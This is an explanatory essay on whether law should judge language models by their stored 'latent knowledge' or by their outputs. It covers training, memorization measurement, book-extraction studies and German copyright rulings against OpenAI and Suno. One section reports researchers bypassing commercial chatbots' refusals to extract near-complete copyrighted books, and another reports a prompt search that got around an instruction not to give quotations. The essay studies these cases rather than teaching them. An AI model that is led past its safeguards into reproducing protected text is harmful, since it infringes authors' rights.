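# Should AI rules treat a model's latent knowledge differently from its outputs?

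## What a model holds and what it says

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. Developers train a model with an automatic procedure that feeds it an enormous collection of writing and adjusts it until it predicts that writing well. The finished model retains some of the writing. It may be able to reproduce a newspaper article nearly word for word, give a private person's address or work through a problem in hazardous chemistry, though most of its users will never see it do any of these things. Latent knowledge is information or ability that someone can obtain from a model although it does not appear in the model's ordinary outputs.

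Legislators, courts and regulators have to decide whether to judge a model by what it contains, by what it produces, or by how hard it is to extract what it contains. The choice comes up in copyright, data protection, safety regulation and the criminal law on prohibited content, and in each it depends on a few facts about how models work.

### How training sets the weights

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) uses the function 2x + 5 as a simple example. Its structure is "a number times x, plus another number", and its parameters are 2 and 5. Changing them to 4 and 7 gives a different result for the same x. A modern model has billions of parameters, which engineers call weights. The weights start as random numbers, and at that stage the model's output is meaningless.

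CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates training with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and gives a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the real next word, "had", and adjusts the weights slightly to make "had" more probable. The model then receives "Mary had", and the process repeats through all the training text. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These adjustments move the weights towards values that make the training text likely, without anyone writing a fact or a line of verse into them.

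This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes one common method, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the rest. Fine-tuning makes a chatbot answer questions, and developers also use it to teach a model to refuse some of them.

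### From weights to words

The weights don't change when someone uses a trained model. The program converts the input into tokens and passes them through layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, point out in their copyright essay *The Files are in the Computer* that the model only produces these probabilities. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability, but a separate procedure, the sampler, picks the token. The program then adds that token to the input and repeats the process.

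A sampler can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The difference is larger than it sounds. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(passage | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

Suppose a model gives every token in a 50-token verse a probability of 0.9. A sampler that always takes the most likely token will print the verse on every attempt. A sampler that draws each token according to the model's probabilities will print it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or roughly once in 200 attempts. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so any judgment of the model based on a few outputs depends partly on the sampler.

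### Stored text, stored facts and abilities

Latent knowledge comes in at least three kinds. The simplest is stored text. Cooper and Grimmelmann count a piece of training data as memorized when someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Different measures of memorization give different totals, but the model's capacity limits all of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates that models store between two and four bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits, a model with seven billion parameters can store about three gigabytes. The training text of a large model runs to trillions of tokens, so the model cannot store most of it word for word.

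Stored facts do not depend on any particular wording. A model can complete a sentence about who played Rose in *Titanic* even if that sentence never appeared in its training data. Abilities are even less tied to particular documents. CSET describes a 2017 project in which OpenAI trained a model only to predict the next character in product reviews, and discovered that part of it was extremely good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, a skill that no page in the training data contained.

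Some physical evidence supports the division. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked components of an open seven-billion-parameter model's weights by how much disturbing them would change the model's error, averaged over many texts. They then deleted the components that mattered least by this measure. A component that serves only a few memorized passages has little effect on the average, so the deletion should harm recitation most, and it did. Word-for-word recall of memorized sequences fell to between 3% and 16% of its earlier level, while performance on factual questions answered from memory held at 74–86% and logical reasoning at 95–106%.

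Arithmetic is clearly an ability, yet performance on it fell to 66–74%, lower than on facts. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The three kinds are better thought of as regions on a scale, and a statute that assumed clear borders between them would be hard to apply to cases like arithmetic.

Models also store facts differently from databases. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that a fact a model learns for one task often fails to appear when a different task calls for it, and that different sets of parameters support the same fact in different tasks. An examiner who asks a question one way and gets no answer has therefore learned little about what the model would say if asked another way.

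### Why a model may not show what it holds

Often the reason is that nobody asks. A model can hold a forgotten poem for years without a single user typing its first line.

Chance is another reason a model may not say what it holds, as with the 50-token verse, and the effect is large for facts. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes models that name Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also giving a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. On one set of questions, a small Llama model's first choice was right 17.2% of the time, but its top five choices included the right answer 57.9% of the time.

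In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hold knowledge that their output probabilities don't reveal. They asked three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) about 1,700 questions on facts such as a person's spouse or a book's author, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. They then compared scores based on the model's own probabilities with scores from a small classifier trained on its internal calculations. The classifier did better on all three models, by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced the right answer once in 1,000 tries.

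That last figure is easy to read too much into. The right answer never came up, so the researchers had to add it to the list before the classifier could rank it. Someone looking for an unknown address would not have the right answer to add. It is fair to ask whether the model "contains" the fact in a sense the law should care about, but the experiment cannot settle that.

The remaining reasons are deliberate. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from giving certain outputs, and the two main types work in different places. One type, refusal training, changes the model's weights but need not remove the knowledge the model refuses to give. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained models to decline both questions they could not answer and unsafe requests. When the safety training came last, the models refused as intended and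 kept their general ability and factual accuracy. In the opposite order, ability and accuracy both dropped substantially. The accuracy test used ordinary questions, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the models kept the knowledge they refused to give.

A filter, by contrast, is separate software that checks inputs or outputs and does not change the weights. Anthropic (2026) released one new model as two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when its filters do not trigger, and about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8, when they do. At launch the filters blocked almost all biology queries, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A biologist asking a harmless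 question would therefore have thought Fable 5 was much weaker than it was.

### Four places where a rule can apply

The law can intervene at four points between a piece of writing and a chatbot's answer: the training data, the weights, the deployed product with its safeguards, and the output. Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the process into eight stages, but most of the legal argument is about these four points.

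Existing law already distinguishes between training data, model weights and finished products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists copyright and the EU's AI Act as the rules that apply to training data, and terms of access, export controls and further AI Act duties as those that apply to weights. The distinction between weights and product has legal force in Europe. Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

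Regulators who address a problem in an AI system can leave its source in the model untouched. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Italy, whose data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but these remedies did not change the model, and the data may well have remained in it. A Chinese court instead located the fault in the app when it convicted the developers of AlienChat of producing obscene material. It reasoned that the parts they had built around the underlying model had brought the material out.

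To illustrate the differences, suppose a company trains a model called Heron. Its weights hold the full lyrics of a song, from a fan site; the home address of a private person, from an old forum post; and a working knowledge of some hazardous chemistry, from thousands of textbooks and papers, none of which is alarming on its own. The company sells access through Heron Chat, which blocks all three. Heron is trained to refuse requests for the address and the chemistry, and a filter compares each answer with a database of lyrics.

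An inspector enforcing a rule on training data can search the collection and will find the lyric and the address within minutes, but finding them doesn't prove that the model retained either. The chemistry is harder because there is no offending document to find, and a rule strict enough to exclude it might also have to exclude much of a university library.

An inspector who opens a file of weights sees only billions of numbers, so the only practical way to examine the model is to run it. Outside Heron Chat there is no lyrics filter, so the song's first line may be enough to bring out the rest. Refusal training still applies to the address and the chemistry because it is part of the weights. Getting past it takes elicitation, which means working to make a model show the most it can do, and two honest inspectors with different budgets could reach different findings about the same file. The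 lyrics, the chemistry and the address also need different kinds of proof. Anyone can compare a lyric with the published song, but an expert has to grade the chemistry, and a plausible address might be a guess.

A product inspector types requests into Heron Chat, sees three refusals and passes it. The verdict is reasonable as long as the safeguards hold, but it no longer applies if the company switches off the filter next week, even though the weights have not changed.

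A rule on outputs applies only once someone gets the model to produce the song, the address or the chemistry. That may be good enough for the song, since the owner can sue afterwards and money is a tolerable remedy. A later remedy helps less when a person's address has reached a stalker, and it could be close to worthless for the chemistry. So whether a rule should cover latent knowledge or outputs probably depends on the kind of knowledge and on whether anyone can undo the harm.

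If the company then publishes Heron's weights, the product inspector's report no longer applies to the copies people download, because the filter stays on the company's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall the weights once they are released.

### The main answers

One answer is to judge only a model's outputs. OpenAI took roughly this position after the *New York Times* sued it in December 2023 and showed GPT-4 reproducing long passages of *Times* articles. The company called the newspaper's prompting misuse and not typical of how people use the product. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Cooper and Grimmelmann quote, made the point by joking that one might as well sue a toothpick company, since a toothpick's length, measured precisely enough and converted into text, would reproduce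 today's *Times*. The position has real advantages, because outputs are what reach people, and a court that looks only at them need not decide what it means for numbers to contain a song.

Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that memorization happens in training, and that a copied passage in an output is a symptom of it. They argue that the text is in the model whether or not anyone asks for it, and that the developer could have trained the model differently. Their argument supports judging the weights, though they add that it does not decide who should win the lawsuits. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies, told The Atlantic (*AI's Memorization Crisis*, 2026) that he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or a set of instructions for making one on request. If judges decide that it contains a copy, plaintiffs could ask them to order the copy destroyed,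 and the company might have to retrain its model from scratch. Courts in Munich and London have already disagreed on whether a model contains a copy.

A rule on weights can be too broad. Read literally, it would treat Gekhman and colleagues' 9%, the answers that nobody could get by asking, the same as a lyric that the model can complete from its first line.

The third answer is to judge by how easily someone can obtain the knowledge, and the toothpick example is a good argument for it. To read the *Times* off a toothpick, you must supply measurements as detailed as the article, so you must already have the article. In the *Times* lawsuit, prompts ranging from a sentence to several paragraphs returned hundreds of words. The two cases differ in how much the person asking must supply. Extraction cost is a broader form of this idea, covering the money, skill, data and access needed to get a given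 piece of latent knowledge out. On that test, Heron's lyric is easy to extract for anyone with the weights and hard for a customer of Heron Chat, which seems right. But extraction cost changes over time. A better technique could lower it overnight and make a lawful set of weights unlawful without anybody having touched them. The same could happen after unlearning, where developers train a model to behave as if it had never learned something, if the knowledge turns out to be only hidden.

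## Measuring how much of a text is stored in a model

Testers check for stored text by running the model and comparing its output with the original. The tests differ in how much of the text the tester may supply and how many attempts are considered reasonable. The choice of test matters to lawyers in copyright cases, who now often cite this research, because one test can show that a model has stored almost none of its training text while another shows that the same model holds nearly all of a novel.

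### Completing a passage

The usual test is prefix completion. A researcher takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 (about 38 English words) and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. The sampler takes the most likely token at every step, so each prefix has only one possible continuation, which either matches or doesn't. Google and Meta have both published such results when releasing models.

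A passage fails the usual test for memorization if the model gets a single token wrong. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model with 12 billion parameters. At the 37th token of the continuation, the correct token was only the second most likely. The usual test always selects the most likely token, so the output diverged from the original and the passage would count as not memorized. When the researchers sampled tokens at random instead, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

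### From one attempt to many

Hayes and colleagues replace the pass or fail with a probability. The probability p of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, as in the 50-token verse earlier. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the passage at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99. Then p, the probability of generating the whole passage in one attempt, is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, and four attempts are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the passage. At 0.9 per token, p falls to about 0.005, and a 95% chance takes 580 attempts. At 0.5 per token, it takes quadrillions of attempts.

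Researchers can calculate this from a single run over the passage, without making 580 attempts, by multiplying together the probabilities the model gives for all its tokens. This requires access to those probabilities, which companies often withhold from outsiders, so most of the precise figures are for open-weight models.

The number of attempts greatly affects the results. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, which were part of Pythia's training data. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia completed 1.3% of them with one attempt and the most likely token each time, and 9.04% with random draws and no practical limit on attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

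The usual test can also overstate how much a user would extract. With the smaller model, a user would need more than 169 attempts per email to be 99.9% sure of getting even 1.3% of the emails. Someone who tries three or four times would see much less than the published rate suggests. Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend a number of attempts, sensibly reasoning that a stock phrase and a phone number call for different tolerances. A legislator who adopted their measure would have to choose the number.

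Exact matching also misses passages that a model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted continuations that differed from the original by up to five token edits. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. The usual test found 0.61% of the passages. Counting every passage with at least a one in 1,000 chance of appearing exactly raised this to 1.42%, and allowing small differences raised it to 2.57%. Some differences were as slight as a space next to a dash, which would not matter to a judge comparing the two texts.

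### The compression test

One objection to all of these measurements is that the tester supplied half the text. In the extreme case, a user pastes in an entire article and asks the model to repeat it, which a capable model will do whether or not it has seen the article before.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a piece of training text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly. They divide the number of tokens in the text by the number in the shortest prompt that works. If the shortest prompt for a 40-token verse has eight tokens, the ratio is 5, and it is hard to argue that the user supplied the verse. If it has 50 tokens, the ratio is 0.8 and the verse does not count as memorized. A search program looks for the shortest prompt, which need not resemble the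 text.

In one case, the program got a particular 16-word line from a small chat model in Meta's open-weight Llama family by adding only two tokens to an ordinary request for a famous quotation. When the researchers instructed the model not to give famous quotations, it refused ordinary requests, but the program found a prompt of nearly the same length that still worked. A test of the weights should give this result, because the instruction had not changed them. The smallest Pythia models had memorized fewer of the famous quotations than the larger ones, and a version with 1.4 billion parameters had memorized almost half. No random strings passed the test, nor did any sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. The search can miss a shorter prompt, so a text that fails the test may still be stored in the model.

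Later work contradicts the clean result on unseen text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran the test on Llama 2 13B with a well-known line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and the line passed. They then tried a remark of similar length that basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta trained the model. The remark also passed, though the model cannot have stored it.

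A likely explanation is that tokens are a poor measure of information. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits, while the next token of a predictable English sentence may need only a few. A short prompt that looks like gibberish could therefore contain much of the information in the sentence. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for a stricter threshold, such as the ratio an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text. A ratio of 1.2 on a single sentence is weak evidence that the model stores the text, but a ratio of 100 on a chapter would be very hard to explain otherwise.

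### Comparison with unseen text

Cooper and colleagues propose running any such test twice, once on training text and once on similar text that cannot have been in the training data. The second result shows how often the model gets a passage right just because the passage is predictable.

A test of OLMo 2 32B used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training data and 5,000 from afterwards. When the model had to supply only the last ten tokens, it correctly completed 7.54% of the older passages. The calculated rate for unseen text was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was just successful prediction. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% for the older passages and 0.04% for unseen text. A claimant's ten-token match is therefore rather weak evidence that the model stored the text, and some earlier research relies on matches about that short.

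### Whole books in open-weight models

Copyright claims concern particular works, and an average over random passages doesn't show how much of any one work a model has stored. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore measured books one at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta and others used for training. They chose half at random and the rest by hand, including popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

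The researchers took 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every ten characters. They calculated how likely each of 14 models was to generate the second half of each passage when given the first half, and counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. A book's score is the share of its characters that fall inside the second half of at least one extracted passage.

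Most models had stored little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B scored about 96.3% on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and had memorized effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. Every model scored under 0.4% on *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The next table gives the scores for the two novels when the required probability is higher.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
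|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The researchers tested the method on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. It could complete a few passages from one Books3 title, Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including lines the book quotes from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Extracting a much-quoted passage from a model is therefore poor evidence that the developer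 copied a book that contains it.

The scores also depend on how much text the tester supplies. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% when given 800. For some books, the scores hardly changed however much context the researchers added, so a long prompt alone does not make a model reproduce a book.

This method still gives the model half of every passage, and the researchers say nobody would copy a book that way. So they tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from its first few words, then gave the model only its own output and the chapter headings. The result was a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. The opening words and headings together made up less than a thousandth of the text. This is an extreme case, and the researchers don't present it as typical.

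*Harry Potter* is unusual in being both stored and easy to extract. In their 2026 work on unseen text, Cooper and colleagues measure storage and ease of extraction separately for other books. To set a threshold for each book, they took a later book by the same author, removed quotations from older sources, and found the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining passage. Any passage in the earlier book with a higher probability counts as memorized. By this standard, the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet within 100,000 attempts per passage, a tester could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% with small errors allowed.

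The gap is so wide because the thresholds are very low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ is far more likely than prose by the same author that the model hasn't seen, but at a thousand attempts a second it would still take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear. The thresholds are rough because each rests on a single comparison book, but raising the one for *The Da Vinci Code* by a factor of 100,000 still leaves 55.6% of the book classed as memorized.

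So for more than half of that novel, a rule about what the weights contain and a rule about what people can realistically get out would lead to opposite conclusions. Cooper and colleagues suggest reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests. The boundary can move, though, because with open weights a tester can replace random sampling with a more systematic search. The search in the near-verbatim study takes about as much computation as 20 attempts per passage, and it can find some sequences that would otherwise take thousands of attempts.

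### Books from commercial models

Commercial chatbots add refusal training and filters, and outsiders can't see the probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four such chatbots in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, to exclude summaries and imitations. The next table shows each model's best run on the first *Harry Potter* book. The costs cover the main run, after the model had begun to continue the book.

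| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards, which was generally much harder for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter. Its 4.0% figure therefore reflects how the product behaves and doesn't show how much of the book is stored in the weights.

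Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright. No model produced any of the romance novel *The Duchess War*, or of a novel published in July 2025 that the researchers included as a check. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models, since they used different settings for each model and report the best run. The models are also old by now. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot by the end of November 2025, though the method still worked on some of the systems in December.

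The study does show that safeguards on major commercial products did not reliably prevent the extraction of stored books. It also found that extracting most of a bestselling novel from Gemini cost less than buying a second-hand paperback, though the paperback would still be a better way to read the book.

### What makes a model store a text

Repetition in the training data seems to matter most in whether a model reproduces a passage. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a test of 1,000 passages on a model called Comma, grouped by how often each passage occurred in the training data. Comma's reproduction rate was 0.9% of attempts for passages that occurred once, 1.1% for those that occurred two to nine times, and 48.5% for those that occurred ten times or more. Only 26 passages were in that last group, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a second model's rate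 was 45.0%. Those 26 passages accounted for nearly 60% of Comma's reproductions.

Repetition in the training data probably explains much of the difference between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. Books3 may contain a novel once, but people quote, excerpt and repost famous novels across the internet. The seven largest models in the book study all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain widely copied quotations.

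Researchers disagree about whether models store text that truly occurs only once in their training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. Once the collection was large enough, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, which suggests that all the successes came from prediction rather than memorization. Cooper and colleagues reply that such studies don't account for near-copies among the supposedly unseen passages, and that a negative result from one method can't refute a well-calibrated positive result from another. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a passage that appears once among trillions of tokens may well leave no recoverable trace, while text from a bestseller appears more than once.

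Larger models also tend to memorize more. For *The Great Gatsby*, the near-verbatim study found 240 extractable sequences in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 535 in the 13-billion model and 4,324 in the 70-billion model. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that memorization rises steadily with size in several model families. But memorization rates differ a good deal between families (the rate is nearly 10% for StarCoder, a model for programming code), and more capable models do not always memorize more.

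Models of about the same size can store very different amounts of the same book, so size can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 70B scored 49.1% on Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model scored 3.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 5.8%. Newer Llama models also tend to store more of particular books than older ones of similar size. Developers' choices evidently affect how much a model memorizes, and developers know that removing duplicates from the training data is one such choice. This weakens any claim that memorization is an unpreventable accident.

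### Capacity and averages

The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from Morris and colleagues, who trained small models on random strings. Random strings have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. If a trained model's predictions allow someone to encode a string in 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising.

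The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Storing each weight as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no data.

Estimates vary between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and reported 0.78 or 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how the line was fitted. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights trained during fine-tuning, and found a lower bound of about two bits per parameter on one model. The 3.6 figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, especially for models thousands of times larger than the ones Morris and colleagues measured.

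Even so, the estimate shows roughly how small the average text's share of a model's capacity is. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. If it divided its capacity equally among those tokens, a novel of 100,000 tokens would get about 190 bits, enough for the title and perhaps the author's name. AI companies are therefore right about the average text when they say their models do not store their training data.

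But training does not divide capacity equally among passages. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization* found that most passages are either well memorized or hardly memorized at all. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and notes that these are averages for particular models and methods. In the book study, Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. If all 200,000 books were the same length, that would be equivalent to 1,200 complete books. The average would be the same if the model had stored about two pages of every 300-page book, so it doesn't show how much of any particular book is stored.

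The model could also store 1,200 complete novels using little of its capacity. As a rough guess, storing a novel takes three bits per token beyond what the model can already predict. A 100,000-token novel would then need 300,000 bits, and 1,200 of them would need 360 million. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can hold about 250 billion bits, so the novels would take up less than 0.2% of its capacity.

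## German, British and EU court rulings on whether a model contains a copy

Judges in Munich have ruled twice that works memorized in a model's weights are copies under copyright law, once for song lyrics and once for melodies. A judge in London reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator, and the EU's highest court is considering a case that raises the same question.

If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, filtering the outputs doesn't solve the company's copyright problem, because the copy exists on every server that holds the weights, even if no user ever asks for the work.

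### The right to copy and the data mining exception

Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction of their works "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", including temporary and indirect copies. A company that downloads a song, converts the file and saves a back-up has therefore made several reproductions before training begins.

The text and data mining exception makes much of this copying lawful. It is in Article 4 of a 2019 EU directive, and Germany's version is Section 44b of its Copyright Act. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. People may copy works for that purpose without paying if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out.

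If a researcher copies 10,000 newspapers to count how often each word appears, nobody can read the newspapers from the resulting table of numbers. A language model is also produced by automated analysis of text, but someone may be able to read parts of its training texts from the model. The Munich judges had to decide whether the text and data mining exception still applies when the results of the analysis contain the work.

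### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the society that manages music rights for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT had returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular texts and that their parameters reflect patterns learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for what they prompt a chatbot to write, and that the data mining exception covered any copying.

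The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's outputs and decided that the songs were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, with the outputs as the only proof.

The court's legal test was whether the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model". The judges did not decide how memorization works in detail. They thought it irrelevant whether one describes the model as storing the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, as reflecting relationships between tokens. It also did not matter that the weights express the lyrics only as probabilities, because under EU case law a copy can be something that people perceive only with technical aids, such as a player for a vinyl record.

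The court accepted that the data mining exception lets a developer analyse grammar, common terms, word choice and the relationships between meanings, and turn the results into parameters. It held that memorizing the lyrics went beyond this and fell outside the exception, because the model had taken in the full lyrics, which interfered with the authors' ability to exploit them.

The judges ruled that the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were a separate infringement. They held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data, designed the models and operated them, while users had typed only simple prompts. GEMA won an injunction, information about the use of the lyrics, and damages. It lost a smaller claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The law firm Taylor Wessing expected an appeal and thought the case could reach the EU's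 Court of Justice.

Under this test, the song in the weights of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, would be a copy even though Heron Chat's filter blocks it. This would be harder to prove than in GEMA's case, because GEMA used ChatGPT's answers as evidence and a working filter would have blocked them.

### GEMA v Suno

On 31 July 2026 the same chamber of the Munich court decided a case about music. Music is harder to compare than lyrics, which a judge can read side by side. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose program turns a short text prompt into a finished song, over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". This time the claim did not cover the lyrics or the rights of performers or record producers.

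According to the legal news service Conventus Law's account of the judgment, Suno trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings, including the six songs. It took them from YouTube by bypassing a download restriction called the Rolling Cipher. It then converted the audio into tokens and rounded the values to a limited set of levels, which discards fine detail. The finished model therefore contains only weights, not recordings. Suno kept it on servers in Germany.

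GEMA prompted the model with a song's lyrics and title and a style tag, but specified nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA entered each prompt unchanged between four and 176 times. Some of the resulting tracks closely resembled the originals, and the court prohibited four acts.

| Act | Law applied | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs for training in the United States | US | Infringement, with no fair use defence |
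| Memorizing the songs in a model kept in Germany | German | Infringement |
| Offering the model to the public | German | Infringement |
| Producing songs that resemble the originals | German | Infringement |

#### Why an inexact copy was enough

In the OpenAI case, the court had described the lyrics as taken over completely. It could not say the same of the songs in the Suno case, because Suno's training process discards detail by design, so it relaxed the requirement. The judges held that a model memorizes a work when its parameters take over at least part of the content itself, and not only the patterns that a model normally extracts. The test depends on which part of the work the model has taken, not how much. A model can therefore memorize the tune of "Daddy Cool" even if it has lost the exact sound of the recording.

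The court compared the model to a progressively stored JPEG and an MP3. The JPEG builds up a picture in several passes, so the information about any one spot is scattered through the file. The MP3 permanently discards sound that people are unlikely to hear. Courts readily treat both as copies, so the comparisons are good answers to the objections that a song in the weights is scattered and that it is incomplete.

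The rulings are weaker on a third difference between a JPEG and a model. A JPEG gives the same picture every time someone opens it, whereas Suno's model might need 176 attempts to produce a recognisable song. Suno argued that a reproduction has to be in a stable state that can be located and retrieved repeatedly. The court replied that the model met this condition for anyone with full access to the parameters, and that the law does not require repeatable retrieval in any case. The first reply is technically sound, since whoever controls the sampler can make it repeat its choices. But Suno's customers had no such control, so the reply shows only that Suno, which held the weights, could retrieve a song repeatedly.

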